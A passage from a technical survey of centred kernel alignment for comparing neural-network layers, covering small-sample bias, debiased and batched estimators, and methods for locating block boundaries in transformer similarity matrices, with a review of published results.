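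*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compares 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. Similarity varied most across datasets for models trained on labelled images, some of which were similar on pictures of pets but dissimilar on the broader ImageNet collection. Pairs of models with very high or very low average similarity changed little between datasets, while pairs in the middle changed more. If the same holds for layers within a model, the intermediate scores around the edge of a block depend most on the dataset.

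Published studies have made quite different choices. Of those in the table, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compares vision models with language models, and two use a vision transformer's class token, an extra token that summarises the image.

| Work | Recorded at | One row is | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 11 sites within attention and the MLP | a token | mathematics problems, Wikipedia, random words |
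| *Unraveling Syntax* | attention outputs and MLP outputs | a token | strings from artificial grammars |
| Goel and colleagues | layer outputs | an average of many uncertain tokens | 200 chatbot conversations |
| *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* | hidden states at each layer | the last token | the same rules in two vocabularies |
| Gröger and colleagues | each layer | the average over a text, or an image's class token | 1,024 image–text pairs |
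| Ciernik and colleagues | for vision transformers, after the final normalisation | an image's class token, scaled to length 1 | 23 image datasets |

These scores are not on a common scale. If one study finds three blocks in a model and another finds none, both results may be correct for the activations each study recorded.

### Why too few rows raise the score

Take two layers with p dimensions each, and fill both activation matrices with independent draws from a standard Gaussian, so that the layers have nothing in common. Each entry of $Y^\top X$ is a sum over n rows of products with mean 0 and variance 1, so its expected square is n. There are p² entries, which makes the numerator of CKA about p²n. In $X^\top X$, the p diagonal entries are each about n, and the other entries, roughly p² of them, have an expected square of n. The squared norm is therefore about pn² + p²n, and the same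 goes for Y. Dividing gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{p^2 n}{p n^2 + p^2 n} = \frac{p}{p+n}$$

For layers with 4,096 dimensions, unrelated activations score about 0.80 with 1,000 rows, 0.29 with 10,000 and 0.04 with 100,000.

This bias comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. An input's inner product with itself is about p in both layers, whatever the layers contain. Inner products between different inputs are as often negative as positive, so their products across the two layers cancel on average. The expected value of tr(KL), np², therefore comes entirely from the diagonal. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) traces the bias to these terms, in which the same input appears twice.

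Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and this reduces the bias. If $\lambda_i$ are the variances along a layer's principal components, its effective number of dimensions is

$$\gamma = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

which equals p when all the variances are equal and approaches 1 when a single component dominates. Repeating the calculation with unequal variances gives, for two unrelated layers a and b,

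$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\gamma_a}{\gamma_a+n}}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_b}{\gamma_b+n}}$$

The bias can therefore differ between layers of the same width, and this can produce a false block. Suppose there are 1,000 rows, each layer in a consecutive run has 1,000 effective dimensions, and each remaining layer has 10. If all the layers were unrelated, pairs within the run would score 0.50, pairs outside it 0.01, and mixed pairs 0.07, so the heatmap would show a clear square. Layers of one model are never wholly unrelated, but Gröger and colleagues show that the inflation persists when two representations share a signal.

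Goel and colleagues apply the ordinary formula to 32 rows. With so few rows, unrelated layers would score 0.90 even if they had only 300 effective dimensions, so the bias may account for some of the uniformly similar scores they found in Llama-3.1-8B. Mitra and Kumar report an average CKA of 0.9997 between English and French sentences in Mistral-7B and conclude that the model represents the two languages almost identically. They calculated each score from the tokens shared by a pair of sentences, which could be as few as three. Unrelated Gaussian activations with 4,096 dimensions would score 0.998 on ten tokens, so without a correction the result is weak evidence for their conclusion.

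In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) measured the effect by comparing a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with random matrices that had the same number of rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steadily with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near 0.

They then compared two image networks with recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at the same pictures. Shuffling the recordings, so that they no longer matched the pictures, barely changed ordinary CKA. Debiased CKA was about 0 with shuffled recordings and slightly positive with the recordings in the correct order. Only the debiased scores recovered the known pattern in which early visual areas resemble early layers and later areas resemble later layers. The bias had hidden this relation with depth,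 which a layer-by-layer matrix is also meant to reveal.

### The debiased estimator

Debiased CKA replaces HSIC with an estimator that never pairs an input with itself. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the Gram matrices before centring, with their diagonals set to zero. Then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1 = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) + \frac{\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \mathbf{1}\;\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde L \mathbf{1}}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \tilde L \mathbf{1}\right]$$

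The first term multiplies matching entries and adds them up, as before. The other two terms take the place of centring, which would mix the diagonal back into the remaining entries. The formula needs at least four inputs. Dividing HSIC₁ between two layers by the product of the square roots of each layer's HSIC₁ with itself gives CKA, as in the ordinary version.

Debiased scores can fall slightly below 0, which means no similarity was detected. HSIC₁ is unbiased, but CKA divides one HSIC₁ estimate by the square root of the product of two others, which leaves a small bias. Chun and colleagues find that this bias is minor compared with the downward bias from recording only some of a network's neurons.

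That second bias matters for anyone who keeps only a random subset of a layer's dimensions to save disk space. Under Chun and colleagues' approximation, keeping 100 dimensions from each of two layers with 100 effective dimensions would roughly halve their debiased score. Keeping every dimension and using fewer tokens is better.

Gröger and colleagues correct the bias with another method that works for any similarity measure. They shuffle the rows of one representation 200 times, find the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, and rescale the real score so that this threshold becomes 0. For CKA, the results closely match the debiased estimator. The correction weakened a well-known finding that vision and language models grow more alike as they improve. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45.

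Within one model, two layers that share a residual stream will nearly always score higher than they do with shuffled rows, whether or not they belong to the same block. The shuffle is more useful as a check on the code, because debiased CKA should be near 0 when the rows no longer match.

### Computing it in batches

To avoid forming one huge Gram matrix, Nguyen and colleagues compute HSIC₁ on small batches and average. For k batches with Gram matrices $K_b$ and $L_b$,

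$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{minibatch}} = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_b \mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_b, L_b)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_b \mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_b, K_b)}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_b \mathrm{HSIC}_1(L_b, L_b)}}$$

They used batches of 256 images and went through the test set ten times, with each image appearing once per pass.

The average converges to the full-data value because HSIC₁, on any set of inputs, equals the average of a fixed quantity over all groups of four different inputs. A random batch contains a random selection of these groups, so its HSIC₁ equals the full-data value on average. A single pass misses every group that is split across batches. Reshuffling before each pass puts new groups in the same batch, and the average settles over repeated passes.

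The ordinary estimator, by contrast, stays biased however many batches one averages. With batches of 256, it converges to the inflated value for 256 rows, which is 0.94 for unrelated Gaussian layers with 4,096 dimensions. One has to average each of the three HSIC₁ values across batches before dividing, because averaging the batches' CKA scores gives a different number.

Inference software for language models processes each text whole, so a batch of 256 tokens may come from a single text. HSIC₁ for that batch then measures how tokens differ within the text, but not between texts. Approximating the full-data value requires drawing each batch's tokens at random from the whole collection.

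### Tokens from the same text

Both estimators treat rows as independent samples, but tokens from the same text aren't independent. They share a topic and a style, and attention copies content between them. Their inner products therefore tend to be high in every layer, like an input's inner product with itself, but removing the diagonal doesn't remove these pairs.

In an extreme case, with 100 texts of 1,000 tokens and identical activations within each text, there would be 100,000 rows but only 100 distinct ones. Two unrelated Gaussian layers with 4,096 dimensions would then score about 0.98, even with the debiased estimator. Real texts are much less uniform, but the number of texts matters as well as the number of tokens. A simple check is to recompute the matrix using one random token from each text. If the scores drop clearly, pairs of tokens from the same text were raising them.

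The usual shuffle of individual tokens doesn't reveal the problem, because it also breaks up the texts. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped samples need shuffles that preserve the groups. If the texts are of equal length, one can match all the tokens of one text, in order, with those of another. In the extreme example, this gives 0.98, whereas shuffling individual tokens gives about 0.

Error bars also have to come from resampling whole texts, because resampling tokens treats them as independent and makes the error bars too narrow. The standard bootstrap draws with replacement, so the same text can be drawn twice. The resulting pairs of identical rows bring back the self-comparisons that debiasing removed. Drawing random halves of the texts without replacement avoids this. For a score that behaves roughly like an average, the spread across random halves is about equal to the standard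 error of the full-data score. Every layer has to use the same draw, so that each half gives a complete matrix.

The number of rows needed depends on the data. Ciernik and colleagues increased the number of ImageNet pictures from one to 40 per class and measured how much the scores changed. Linear CKA stabilised at 10,000 pictures, while an RBF kernel with a narrow width needed 30,000. They confirmed this with 500 random subsets, though the RBF scores still varied slightly more. Each picture gave one row, so 10,000 tokens from a few dozen texts would not be equivalent to 10,000 pictures. Their method, which for a language model means adding texts until the matrix stops changing, carries over better than their specific numbers.

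### What to record and report

1. Choose texts that resemble the model's intended use, plus a second, different collection. Report the source, the number of texts and their lengths in tokens.
2. Record the residual stream after every layer, before normalisation, with all its dimensions. Add the attention and MLP outputs, in separate matrices, if the question concerns computation.
3. Report what one row is and which tokens are missing, including padding and the first token. When averaging over texts, cut them to equal length.
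4. Compute debiased linear CKA, drawing each batch from many texts. Report the kernel, the number of rows, the width of the layers, the batch size and the number of passes.
5. Shuffle one layer's rows and confirm that the score is near 0. Then recompute the matrix with one token per text.
6. Double the number of texts and confirm that the matrix barely changes.
7. Recompute the matrix on at least 100 random halves of the texts, and report the spread of each score.

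## Locating block boundaries

Reporting block boundaries requires a rule for identifying which adjacent layers they fall between, based on the CKA matrix. It also requires some evidence that the rule wouldn't find similar boundaries in a matrix without blocks. Researchers have published several rules but little of this evidence.

### What misleads the eye

The colours in a heatmap depend on the range of scores chosen for its scale. Lee and colleagues plot how CKA between layers changed during reasoning training and clip the scale at ±0.06, so changes of 0.06 and 0.3 have the same colour. Clipping makes small changes visible, but the edge of a solid patch shows only where the change reaches 0.06.

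Block boundaries are hard to see when most CKA scores are close to 1. Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, computed CKA matrices for 13 language models. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, 590 of the 630 pairs of layers score 0.8 or more. Plotted on a colour scale from 0 to 1, such a matrix looks like one bright square, and a drop from 0.999 to 0.99 is invisible even though the shortfall from 1 has grown tenfold. Plotting the angle whose cosine is the CKA score spreads these values out, so 0.999 becomes 2.6 degrees, 0.99 becomes 8.1 and 0.9 becomes 25.8.

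Counting the layer pairs with CKA above a threshold doesn't help much in locating block boundaries. Usama and Jung find 3.6 to 15.9 times as many non-adjacent pairs as adjacent pairs above 0.8, and take this as evidence that similarity between layers isn't local. But a 36-layer model has 595 non-adjacent pairs and only 35 adjacent ones. If CKA were 0.97 to the power of the distance between layers, the model would have no blocks, yet every pair up to seven layers apart would exceed 0.8. That is 189 non-adjacent pairs and 35 adjacent ones, a ratio of 5.4.

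### The transition score

Goel and colleagues compare adjacent rows of the similarity matrix M. Row l lists how similar layer l is to every layer in the model, and the transition score is the distance between one row and the next:

$$\delta_l = \|M_{l+1,:} - M_{l,:}\|_2$$

If layers l and l + 1 resemble the same other layers to the same degree, δ is small. A large peak in δ indicates a block boundary.

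Two hypothetical models have six layers each. The first has two blocks of three layers, with a CKA of 0.95 between layers in the same block and 0.4 between layers in different blocks. In the second, the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$ decays smoothly as $0.9^{|i-j|}$.

$$M_{\text{blocks}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & .95 & .95 & .4 & .4 & .4 \\ .95 & 1 & .95 & .4 & .4 & .4 \\ .95 & .95 & 1 & .4 & .4 & .4 \\ .4 & .4 & .4 & 1 & .95 & .95 \\ .4 & .4 & .4 & .95 & 1 & .95 \\ .4 & .4 & .4 & .95 & .95 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad M_{\text{smooth}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & .90 & .81 & .73 & .66 & .59 \\ .90 & 1 & .90 & .81 & .73 & .66 \\ .81 & .90 & 1 & .90 & .81 & .73 \\ .73 & .81 & .90 & 1 & .90 & .81 \\ .66 & .73 & .81 & .90 & 1 & .90 \\ .59 & .66 & .73 & .81 & .90 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

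In the two-block matrix, rows 3 and 4 differ by 0.55 in four places and by 0.6 in two, so $\delta_3 = \sqrt{4(0.55)^2 + 2(0.6)^2} \approx 1.39$. Rows 1 and 2 differ by 0.05 in two places, so $\delta_1 \approx 0.07$, and the other scores within blocks are the same. In the smooth matrix, the five scores are 0.210, 0.219, 0.222, 0.219 and 0.210.

Even in the smooth matrix, the score is highest at the middle step, so software that reports the largest peak would place a boundary there. A fixed threshold avoids this in the example but won't carry over to other models. If two blocks of a and b layers differ by a contrast c, and every other layer resembles both equally, δ at their boundary is roughly $c\sqrt{a+b}$. The same contrast therefore scores twice as high between two blocks of eight layers as between two blocks of two.

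A simpler score is 1 minus the CKA of two adjacent layers. In the two-block matrix it is 0.6 at the boundary and 0.05 elsewhere, while in the smooth matrix it is 0.1 at every step. This score is enough to locate the boundary in some models. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) reports a sharp drop in CKA between layers 5 and 6 of a 12-layer language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. Layers 1 to 5 have an average CKA of 0.808 with one another, and layers 6 to 12 have an average of 0.998.

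Both scores peak twice around a single odd layer, once at the step into it and once at the step out. If layer 9 is the odd one, the CKA between layers 8 and 10 will still be high, which shows that the representation returns to roughly what it was before. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* averages each layer's CKA with its neighbours on both sides and looks for low values. This identifies layers rather than the steps between them. With one neighbour on each side, layers 3 and 4 of the two-block matrix both get 0.675, and the boundary lies between them.

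### Contiguous segmentation

The transition score judges each step separately. Jacobs and colleagues choose all the boundaries together, with a procedure they call max-cut. The user sets a number k, and the algorithm divides the L layers into k contiguous segments. (A segment is whatever the algorithm returns, whether or not it is a real block.) A segment running from layer i to layer j, with n = j − i + 1 layers, has as its score the average of its square in the matrix:

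$$g(i,j) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{p=i}^{j}\sum_{q=i}^{j} M_{pq}$$

The algorithm maximises the sum of the k scores. Jacobs and colleagues apply it to cosine similarities, but it works equally well on a CKA matrix.

Trying every division gets expensive, since there are 6.7 million ways to cut 36 layers into eight segments. Dynamic programming avoids this by building on shorter problems. Whatever the last segment is, the layers before it must themselves be divided in the best possible way. Let dp[t, j] be the best total for the first j layers in t segments. Then

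$$\mathrm{dp}[1,j] = g(1,j), \qquad \mathrm{dp}[t,j] = \max_i \big\{\mathrm{dp}[t-1,i] + g(i+1,j)\big\}$$

where i is the last layer before the final segment. A minimum segment length m restricts which values of i the algorithm tries. It also stores the best i for each entry, and following these back from dp[k, L] recovers the boundaries. A table of running sums, computed once, gives any g from four lookups. The whole search takes time proportional to kL² and memory proportional to kL, which is negligible even for a model with 80 layers.

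Asked for two segments, the algorithm cuts the two-block matrix after layer 3, for a total of 0.967 + 0.967 = 1.933. The next best cuts, after layers 2 and 4, total 1.731. The smooth matrix also gets a cut:

| Cut after layer | Two-block matrix | Smooth matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | 1.696 | 1.852 |
| 2 or 4 | 1.731 | 1.831 |
| 3 | 1.933 | 1.827 |

In the smooth matrix, the best-scoring cut separates one layer from the other five. A one-layer segment contains only a diagonal entry, so it scores 1, and it counts as much in the total as a five-layer segment. With m = 2, the cut moves to layer 2 or 4, and with m = 3 it moves to layer 3. Dividing by n instead of n², so that every layer counts equally, also puts the cut after layer 3. None of these changes moves the cut in the two-block matrix. If a boundary shifts when m or the weighting changes, its position is probably an artefact of the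 settings.

Jacobs and colleagues used the procedure to split DINOv2, a 12-layer vision transformer, into k = 2, 3 and 4 segments. With k = 2 the cut falls after layer 7, k = 3 adds a cut after layer 10, and k = 4 adds another after layer 4. The objective cannot be used to choose k, because its total rises with every added segment and is highest when each layer is its own segment.

*SGLP* (2024), a method for removing layers from large networks, uses a similar dynamic programme but first reduces each row of the matrix to its sum, then looks for segments within which the sums vary little. In the two-block matrix every row sums to 4.1, so the sums don't reveal the boundary. In the smooth matrix the sums are 4.69, 5.00, 5.15, 5.15, 5.00 and 4.69, and the best single cut comes after layer 1 or layer 5. Real blocks differ in size and tightness, so their sums will rarely match exactly, but summing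 a row still discards information about which other layers that layer resembles.

### Clustering without contiguity

Usama and Jung allow groups to include non-adjacent layers. They apply spectral clustering to a network in which each layer is a node and the similarity scores are the link strengths. If S is the similarity matrix and D is the diagonal matrix of each layer's total similarity, the method takes the eigenvectors of D − S with the smallest eigenvalues, excluding the constant one. Each layer's entries in these eigenvectors are its coordinates, and strongly linked layers get similar coordinates. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the layers by their coordinates.

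A method that allows non-contiguous groups can find similarities that a contiguous method has to ignore. In Qwen2.5-7B, Usama and Jung report a group made up of the first three layers and the last three, which is not a block because it is not contiguous. The details are uncertain because the paper elsewhere describes the late part of the group as layers 19 to 27, not 25 to 27, and lists six groups for a setting that should give 14.

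The user again has to choose the number of groups. Usama and Jung set it to the number of layers they want to keep in a compressed model. This makes sense for compression, but it is unrelated to how many blocks the matrix contains. With the number set to two, spectral clustering splits the smooth matrix down the middle, so it can return contiguous groups even when a matrix has no blocks.

### Comparing with a smooth matrix

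A cut means something only if the matrix supports it better than a smooth matrix would. To build a suitable comparison, average the observed matrix along each diagonal, and use the average for every pair of layers at that distance:

$$S_{ij} = c(|i-j|), \qquad c(d) = \frac{1}{L-d}\sum_{l=1}^{L-d} M_{l,\,l+d}$$

S has the same average decay as M but no preferred boundary position. For the two-block matrix, c is 0.84 at distance 1, 0.675 at distance 2 and 0.4 beyond that. The highest transition score is 0.51 in S, compared with 1.39 in M, and the best division into two segments totals 1.73 in S, compared with 1.93 in M.

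With real data, S also needs sampling noise. One can take the difference between the CKA matrix from a random half of the texts and the CKA matrix from all of them, add it to S and record the highest δ. Repeating this for many random halves shows how high δ can get when there is noise but no boundary.

A model can also change faster at some depths than at others. If δ rises over six steps and falls over the next six, the observed matrix will differ from S, but no block ends at a single step. A boundary should stand out from the steps next to it, as 1.39 does from 0.07.

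Published comparisons tend to use a weaker alternative. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) use the cosine similarity of adjacent layers to describe three phases in three language models. They report that the pattern disappears when they shuffle the layers or use an untrained model. Shuffling destroys the similarity between neighbouring layers, so a band of similarity that simply fades with distance between layers would pass this test too.

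*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) takes similarity matrices that compare the layers of two different models and tests them against versions reassembled from patches of 5 × 5 or 10 × 10 cells, which keep local patterns but scramble large-scale ones. For every pair of models, similarity near the diagonal is significantly higher in the original matrix than in the reassembled ones. This shows that layers at similar depths match, which was the paper's question, but the test wouldn't distinguish blocks from a smoothly fading band, because both have higher similarity near the diagonal.

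### Resampled inputs and retrained models

To check how precisely the data locate a boundary, one can recompute the matrix on random halves of the texts and measure the share of halves in which the boundary falls between the same two layers. If it falls after layer 15 in 60% of the halves and after layer 16 in the rest, the report should give its location as "between layers 15 and 17".

Changing the kind of text is a harder test. Usama and Jung grouped the layers of three models separately using web text, Wikipedia, code and mathematics papers. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The index between the web-text grouping and each of the others never fell below 0.842.

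*Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) locates boundaries by adding three signals at each step between adjacent layers: 1 minus the layers' CKA, the change in how well simple classifiers can read linguistic properties from the activations, and the change in attention patterns. Using 1,000 bootstrap resamples, it then looks for peaks in the total that stand out from their surroundings by more than a set amount and lie at least three layers apart. Each of eight Llama and Qwen models has exactly two such peaks, which divide its layers into three phases. This is better evidence for three phases than a segmentation with the number fixed at three, because the procedure could have returned a different number, but the count still depends on the thresholds for how far peaks must stand out and how far apart they must be.

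An algorithm can place a boundary at the same layer in every text sample even when the CKA matrix has no blocks. A smooth matrix computed from plenty of text barely changes between samples, so the algorithm keeps dividing it in the same place. If similarity between layers decays slightly faster near the input, the boundary will be placed there.

Retraining the same model from a different random start tests whether a boundary comes from the architecture and data or from one particular run. A boundary that moves between runs can still be real in each of them, as with the large square that Nguyen and colleagues found in image networks. This test usually takes too much compute for large language models, and the random seeds in published studies often vary something other than the original training. Usama and Jung use three to five seeds per model, but these vary the training that repairs the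 compressed model, while the original model and its matrix stay the same.

### Penalising extra blocks

Another approach chooses the segments that minimise the sum of their losses plus a penalty that grows with the number of segments. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) states this general form in looking for sudden changes during training.

A suitable cost for a CKA matrix is

$$C(i,j) = n - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=i}^{j}\sum_{q=i}^{j} M_{pq}$$

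Since CKA is the cosine between two layers' centred Gram matrices, we can scale each Gram matrix to length 1. The cost is then the total squared distance of a segment's Gram matrices from their average. The lowest total costs for the six-layer examples are:

| Segments | Two-block matrix | Smooth matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

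Adding a second segment to the two-block matrix reduces the unpenalised objective by 1.70, and adding a third reduces it by only 0.05, so any penalty per segment between those values gives two segments. The smooth matrix gives one segment for penalties above 0.54, two for penalties between 0.22 and 0.54, and three or more for penalties below 0.22.

*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) tests its boundaries, which are dates, by dividing and multiplying the chosen penalty by √3, which gives a 3-fold range. The boundaries that remain at the largest penalty are its strongest candidates. The two-block result holds over a 34-fold range of penalties, but the two-segment result for the smooth matrix holds over only a 2.4-fold range, so it can't hold across the whole 3-fold range.

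That study chooses its penalty with a score modelled on the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of segments. The standard form of this criterion assumes independent observations, but the layers of a transformer are far from independent. It seems safer to set the penalty using S, the smooth matrix with the same average decay, and take the lowest value that leaves S unsplit. In the two-block example this penalty is 1.04, and the real boundary improves the fit by 1.70, so it is kept.

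The results of a penalised search depend heavily on the scale of the penalty. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) divides Reddit discussions of AI in education into periods according to their mix of topics. A dynamic programme set to find one to five boundaries returned the requested number each time, and each larger set contained the smaller ones. A penalised search found none at any penalty from 5 to 50. The paper interprets this as gradual change but still adopts two boundaries. That interpretation may well be right, but squared differences between monthly topic shares are small, so a penalty of 5 may have been too high for the search to find any boundary.

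Some matrices contain both a boundary and a gradual change. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) compares seven successive states of a model that applies the same computation repeatedly. The first two states have a CKA of 0.996 with each other and roughly 0.33 to 0.65 with the rest. The last five have a CKA of at least 0.907 with one another and drift apart gradually. An algorithm set to find three segments would have to make at least one cut either between the first two states, which are nearly identical, or somewhere in the gradual drift of the last five.

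### What published studies check

| Study | Rule for boundaries | What sets the number of blocks | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | peaks in the transition score | which peaks count as large | none reported |
| Jacobs and colleagues | max-cut segmentation | the user: 2, 3 or 4 | comparison with random divisions |
| Usama and Jung | spectral clustering | the size of the compressed model | four kinds of text |
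| *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* | peaks in three combined signals | thresholds for height and spacing | bootstrap resamples |
| *CAST* | sharp changes in the CKA heatmap | three phases identified beforehand | none reported |

None of the procedures in the table makes a comparison with a smooth matrix of the same average decay, penalises the number of blocks, or repeats the original model's training. Jacobs and colleagues come closest to testing their boundaries directly. They train small substitute models on each division, and the max-cut divisions often beat random ones by more than one standard deviation.

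Other studies fix the number of blocks in less obvious ways. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) plots similarity against depth for eight models and finds that it rises, levels off and then falls. It then searches each half of the curve for the point where it bends most. Any curve of this shape yields two such points, so the method always divides it into three phases.

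For some purposes the number of blocks doesn't matter. Goel and colleagues need varied layers to feed a draft model, and ranking steps by δ is enough for that, without a threshold. Lee and colleagues avoid boundaries in their first step. They use the similarity matrix to give each recording site a coordinate, so that sites with similar relations to the rest of the model lie close together. Averaging the coordinates within each layer gives a curve over depth. Such a curve describes a smoothly fading matrix better than a set of segments does.

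## What the matrices of transformers show

Published similarity matrices of transformers range from two sharply separated blocks to nearly uniform similarity across all layers. Much of this variation depends on the training objective and the similarity measure, so the same model can appear to have blocks in one paper but not in another.

### Fine-tuned encoders

In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) studied RoBERTa (12 layers), ALBERT (24) and ELECTRA (12), three encoders that read a whole text at once rather than from left to right. They fine-tuned each model on twelve language tasks, such as rating film reviews or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They then computed linear CKA on the classifier token, whose final vector goes to the task's output head, using one row per validation example.

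Before fine-tuning, ALBERT's matrix on the sentence-inference task RTE showed a band of high similarity along the diagonal that faded as layers got further apart. After fine-tuning, it had two blocks, roughly the first 10 layers and the last 14. Almost every fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT model had two such blocks, and RoBERTa's were often more distinct. The early layers still resembled layers of the untuned model, but the late layers didn't resemble any of them. The study used the ordinary CKA estimator, and some validation sets have only a few hundred examples, so the scores within blocks may be somewhat too high.

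Phang and colleagues suspected that the late layers added little, and tested this by sending the classifier token from an intermediate layer straight to the output head, with no further training. In the RoBERTa model for Yelp reviews, discarding the top four layers lowered the score only from 96.1 to 95.5. ALBERT could lose a larger share of its layers. The CKA matrix alone couldn't have shown this, because CKA ignores rotations and an output head does not. The late layers must therefore have used nearly the same coordinates as well as the same arrangement. Training a new output head on the untuned model's layers worked much worse, so the score depended on fine-tuning the layers below the cut.

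Skipping a single layer of RoBERTa usually made little difference, unless it was the first. Several late layers could be skipped together with little effect, but skipping more than two consecutive middle layers badly hurt performance on two sentence-inference tasks.

Unlike RoBERTa and ALBERT, ELECTRA had late layers that were highly dissimilar on many tasks, including the last two. Its performance fell quickly when just one or two layers were removed, even if the output head was retrained. Phang and colleagues suggest that this is because ELECTRA learns to detect replaced tokens, whereas RoBERTa and ALBERT learn to fill in masked ones, but they did not test this explanation.

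### Vision transformers in 2021 and 2022

Whether a transformer's layers look uniform depends on what they are compared with. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared vision transformers with ResNets, mostly trained on JFT-300M, a very large collection of labelled images. The study used debiased CKA in batches of 1,024 images, and smaller batches gave the same results. The ResNet matrices had separate lower and higher stages. In the vision transformers, lower and higher layers were much more alike, and the heatmap had a regular grid. The grid probably reflects the recording sites, since the study included normalisation outputs and hidden MLP activations along with layer outputs.

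Raghu and colleagues then trained vision transformers without residual connections in one layer. The matrix split into two blocks at that layer, with very little similarity between the layers before and after it. Removing the connections from a middle layer lowered performance by 4%. The uniform pattern therefore depended on the residual stream carrying content past each layer.

*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (Xie, Geng and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of training the same 12-layer vision transformer. CKA between layers was about 0.9 to 1.0 with masked-image training, in which the model fills in hidden patches, and about 0.5 to 1.0 with supervised training on labels. A third model, trained by contrastive learning to recognise altered views of the same image, had a CKA matrix similar to that of the masked-image model, but its attention patterns resembled those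 of the supervised model.

Raghu and colleagues call supervised vision transformers uniform in comparison with ResNets, while Xie and colleagues say the similarities within one such transformer vary greatly in comparison with masked-image training. Both descriptions are reasonable because the comparisons are different.

To check whether similar layers were interchangeable, Xie and colleagues loaded the pretrained layers in random order and then fine-tuned the model. On pose estimation, shuffling lowered the masked model's score by 0.3 points and the supervised model's by 0.9. On depth estimation, it raised their errors by 0.052 and 0.067 respectively. This is only weak evidence that the masked model's layers are more interchangeable, because the differences are small and fine-tuning can undo much of the effect of shuffling. In another experiment, dropping the last two to eight layers before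 fine-tuning improved a supervised model's pose estimation but not that of the masked models. If near-uniform CKA meant that the top layers were dispensable, one would expect the reverse, although the matrices came from a different architecture.

Newer image encoders have blocks, including the DINOv2 model that Jacobs and colleagues segmented. *Loop to Look Better* (2026) computed CKA matrices for six image encoders from vision-language models and found a few bright squares in each matrix, in different places for each architecture. It used the matrices to choose a run of layers to repeat. Repeating a run inside a middle-to-late block gave steadier gains than repeating a very early run or one that crossed a strong boundary.

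### Three phases in language models

*CAST* examined GPT-2, RoBERTa, Llama-3.2-1B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model on 2,000 sequences from Wikipedia articles. It recorded activations after normalisation and before the residual addition, and compared them using CKA with an RBF kernel. The paper reports an early, a middle and a late block, which it names feature extraction, compression and specialisation. It identifies these blocks from a heatmap and gives no layer numbers for their boundaries. Usama and Jung describe a similar division in their 13 language models, with a large middle block between an early and a late phase.

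Pandey and colleagues place their two boundaries at one quarter and three quarters of the depth in every model. Because they set the boundaries by formula, the matching positions are not evidence that the three models divide at the same relative depth. The cosine similarity of adjacent layers in GPT-2 does differ between phases, at 0.35–0.55 in the first and 0.70–0.85 in the second.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) suggests that block boundaries often don't follow the quarter-depth rule. For each layer, the paper finds the direction that represents each vocabulary item, then uses CKA to compare how two layers arrange these directions, so the matrix rows are vocabulary items instead of inputs. It sets boundaries from CKA together with other signals, such as how closely a layer's readout agrees with the final prediction. The coherent middle region begins around layer 4 of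 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and around layer 34 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, whereas the quarter-depth rule would start it at layers 8 and 20. In Qwen3-14B the region covers layers 6 to 37, which leaves almost no layers for a late phase.

Block boundaries also depend on how much detail the measure captures. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* compares the main directions of adjacent layers instead of using CKA, and the boundaries it finds move by one to three layers as the number of directions changes.

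### Collapsed layers in diffusion language models

A diffusion language model fills in masked text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) compared LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, with Llama-3.1-8B, which has nearly the same architecture. They ran 128 web texts of 2,048 tokens each through both models and averaged the cosine similarity between each token's vectors at two layers.

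In LLaDA, runs of more than 15 early layers were almost identical. In Llama, the early layers were distinct and the later ones more alike. Much of LLaDA's similarity came from a single dimension, which was up to five times as large as the next largest and stayed large on every token. Leaving this dimension out of the calculation lowered the similarities, but LLaDA's layers were still more alike than Llama's. Removing it from the model itself reduced accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 83% to 0%, and the model repeated one word over and over. Removing Llama's largest dimension reduced its accuracy by 4 points.

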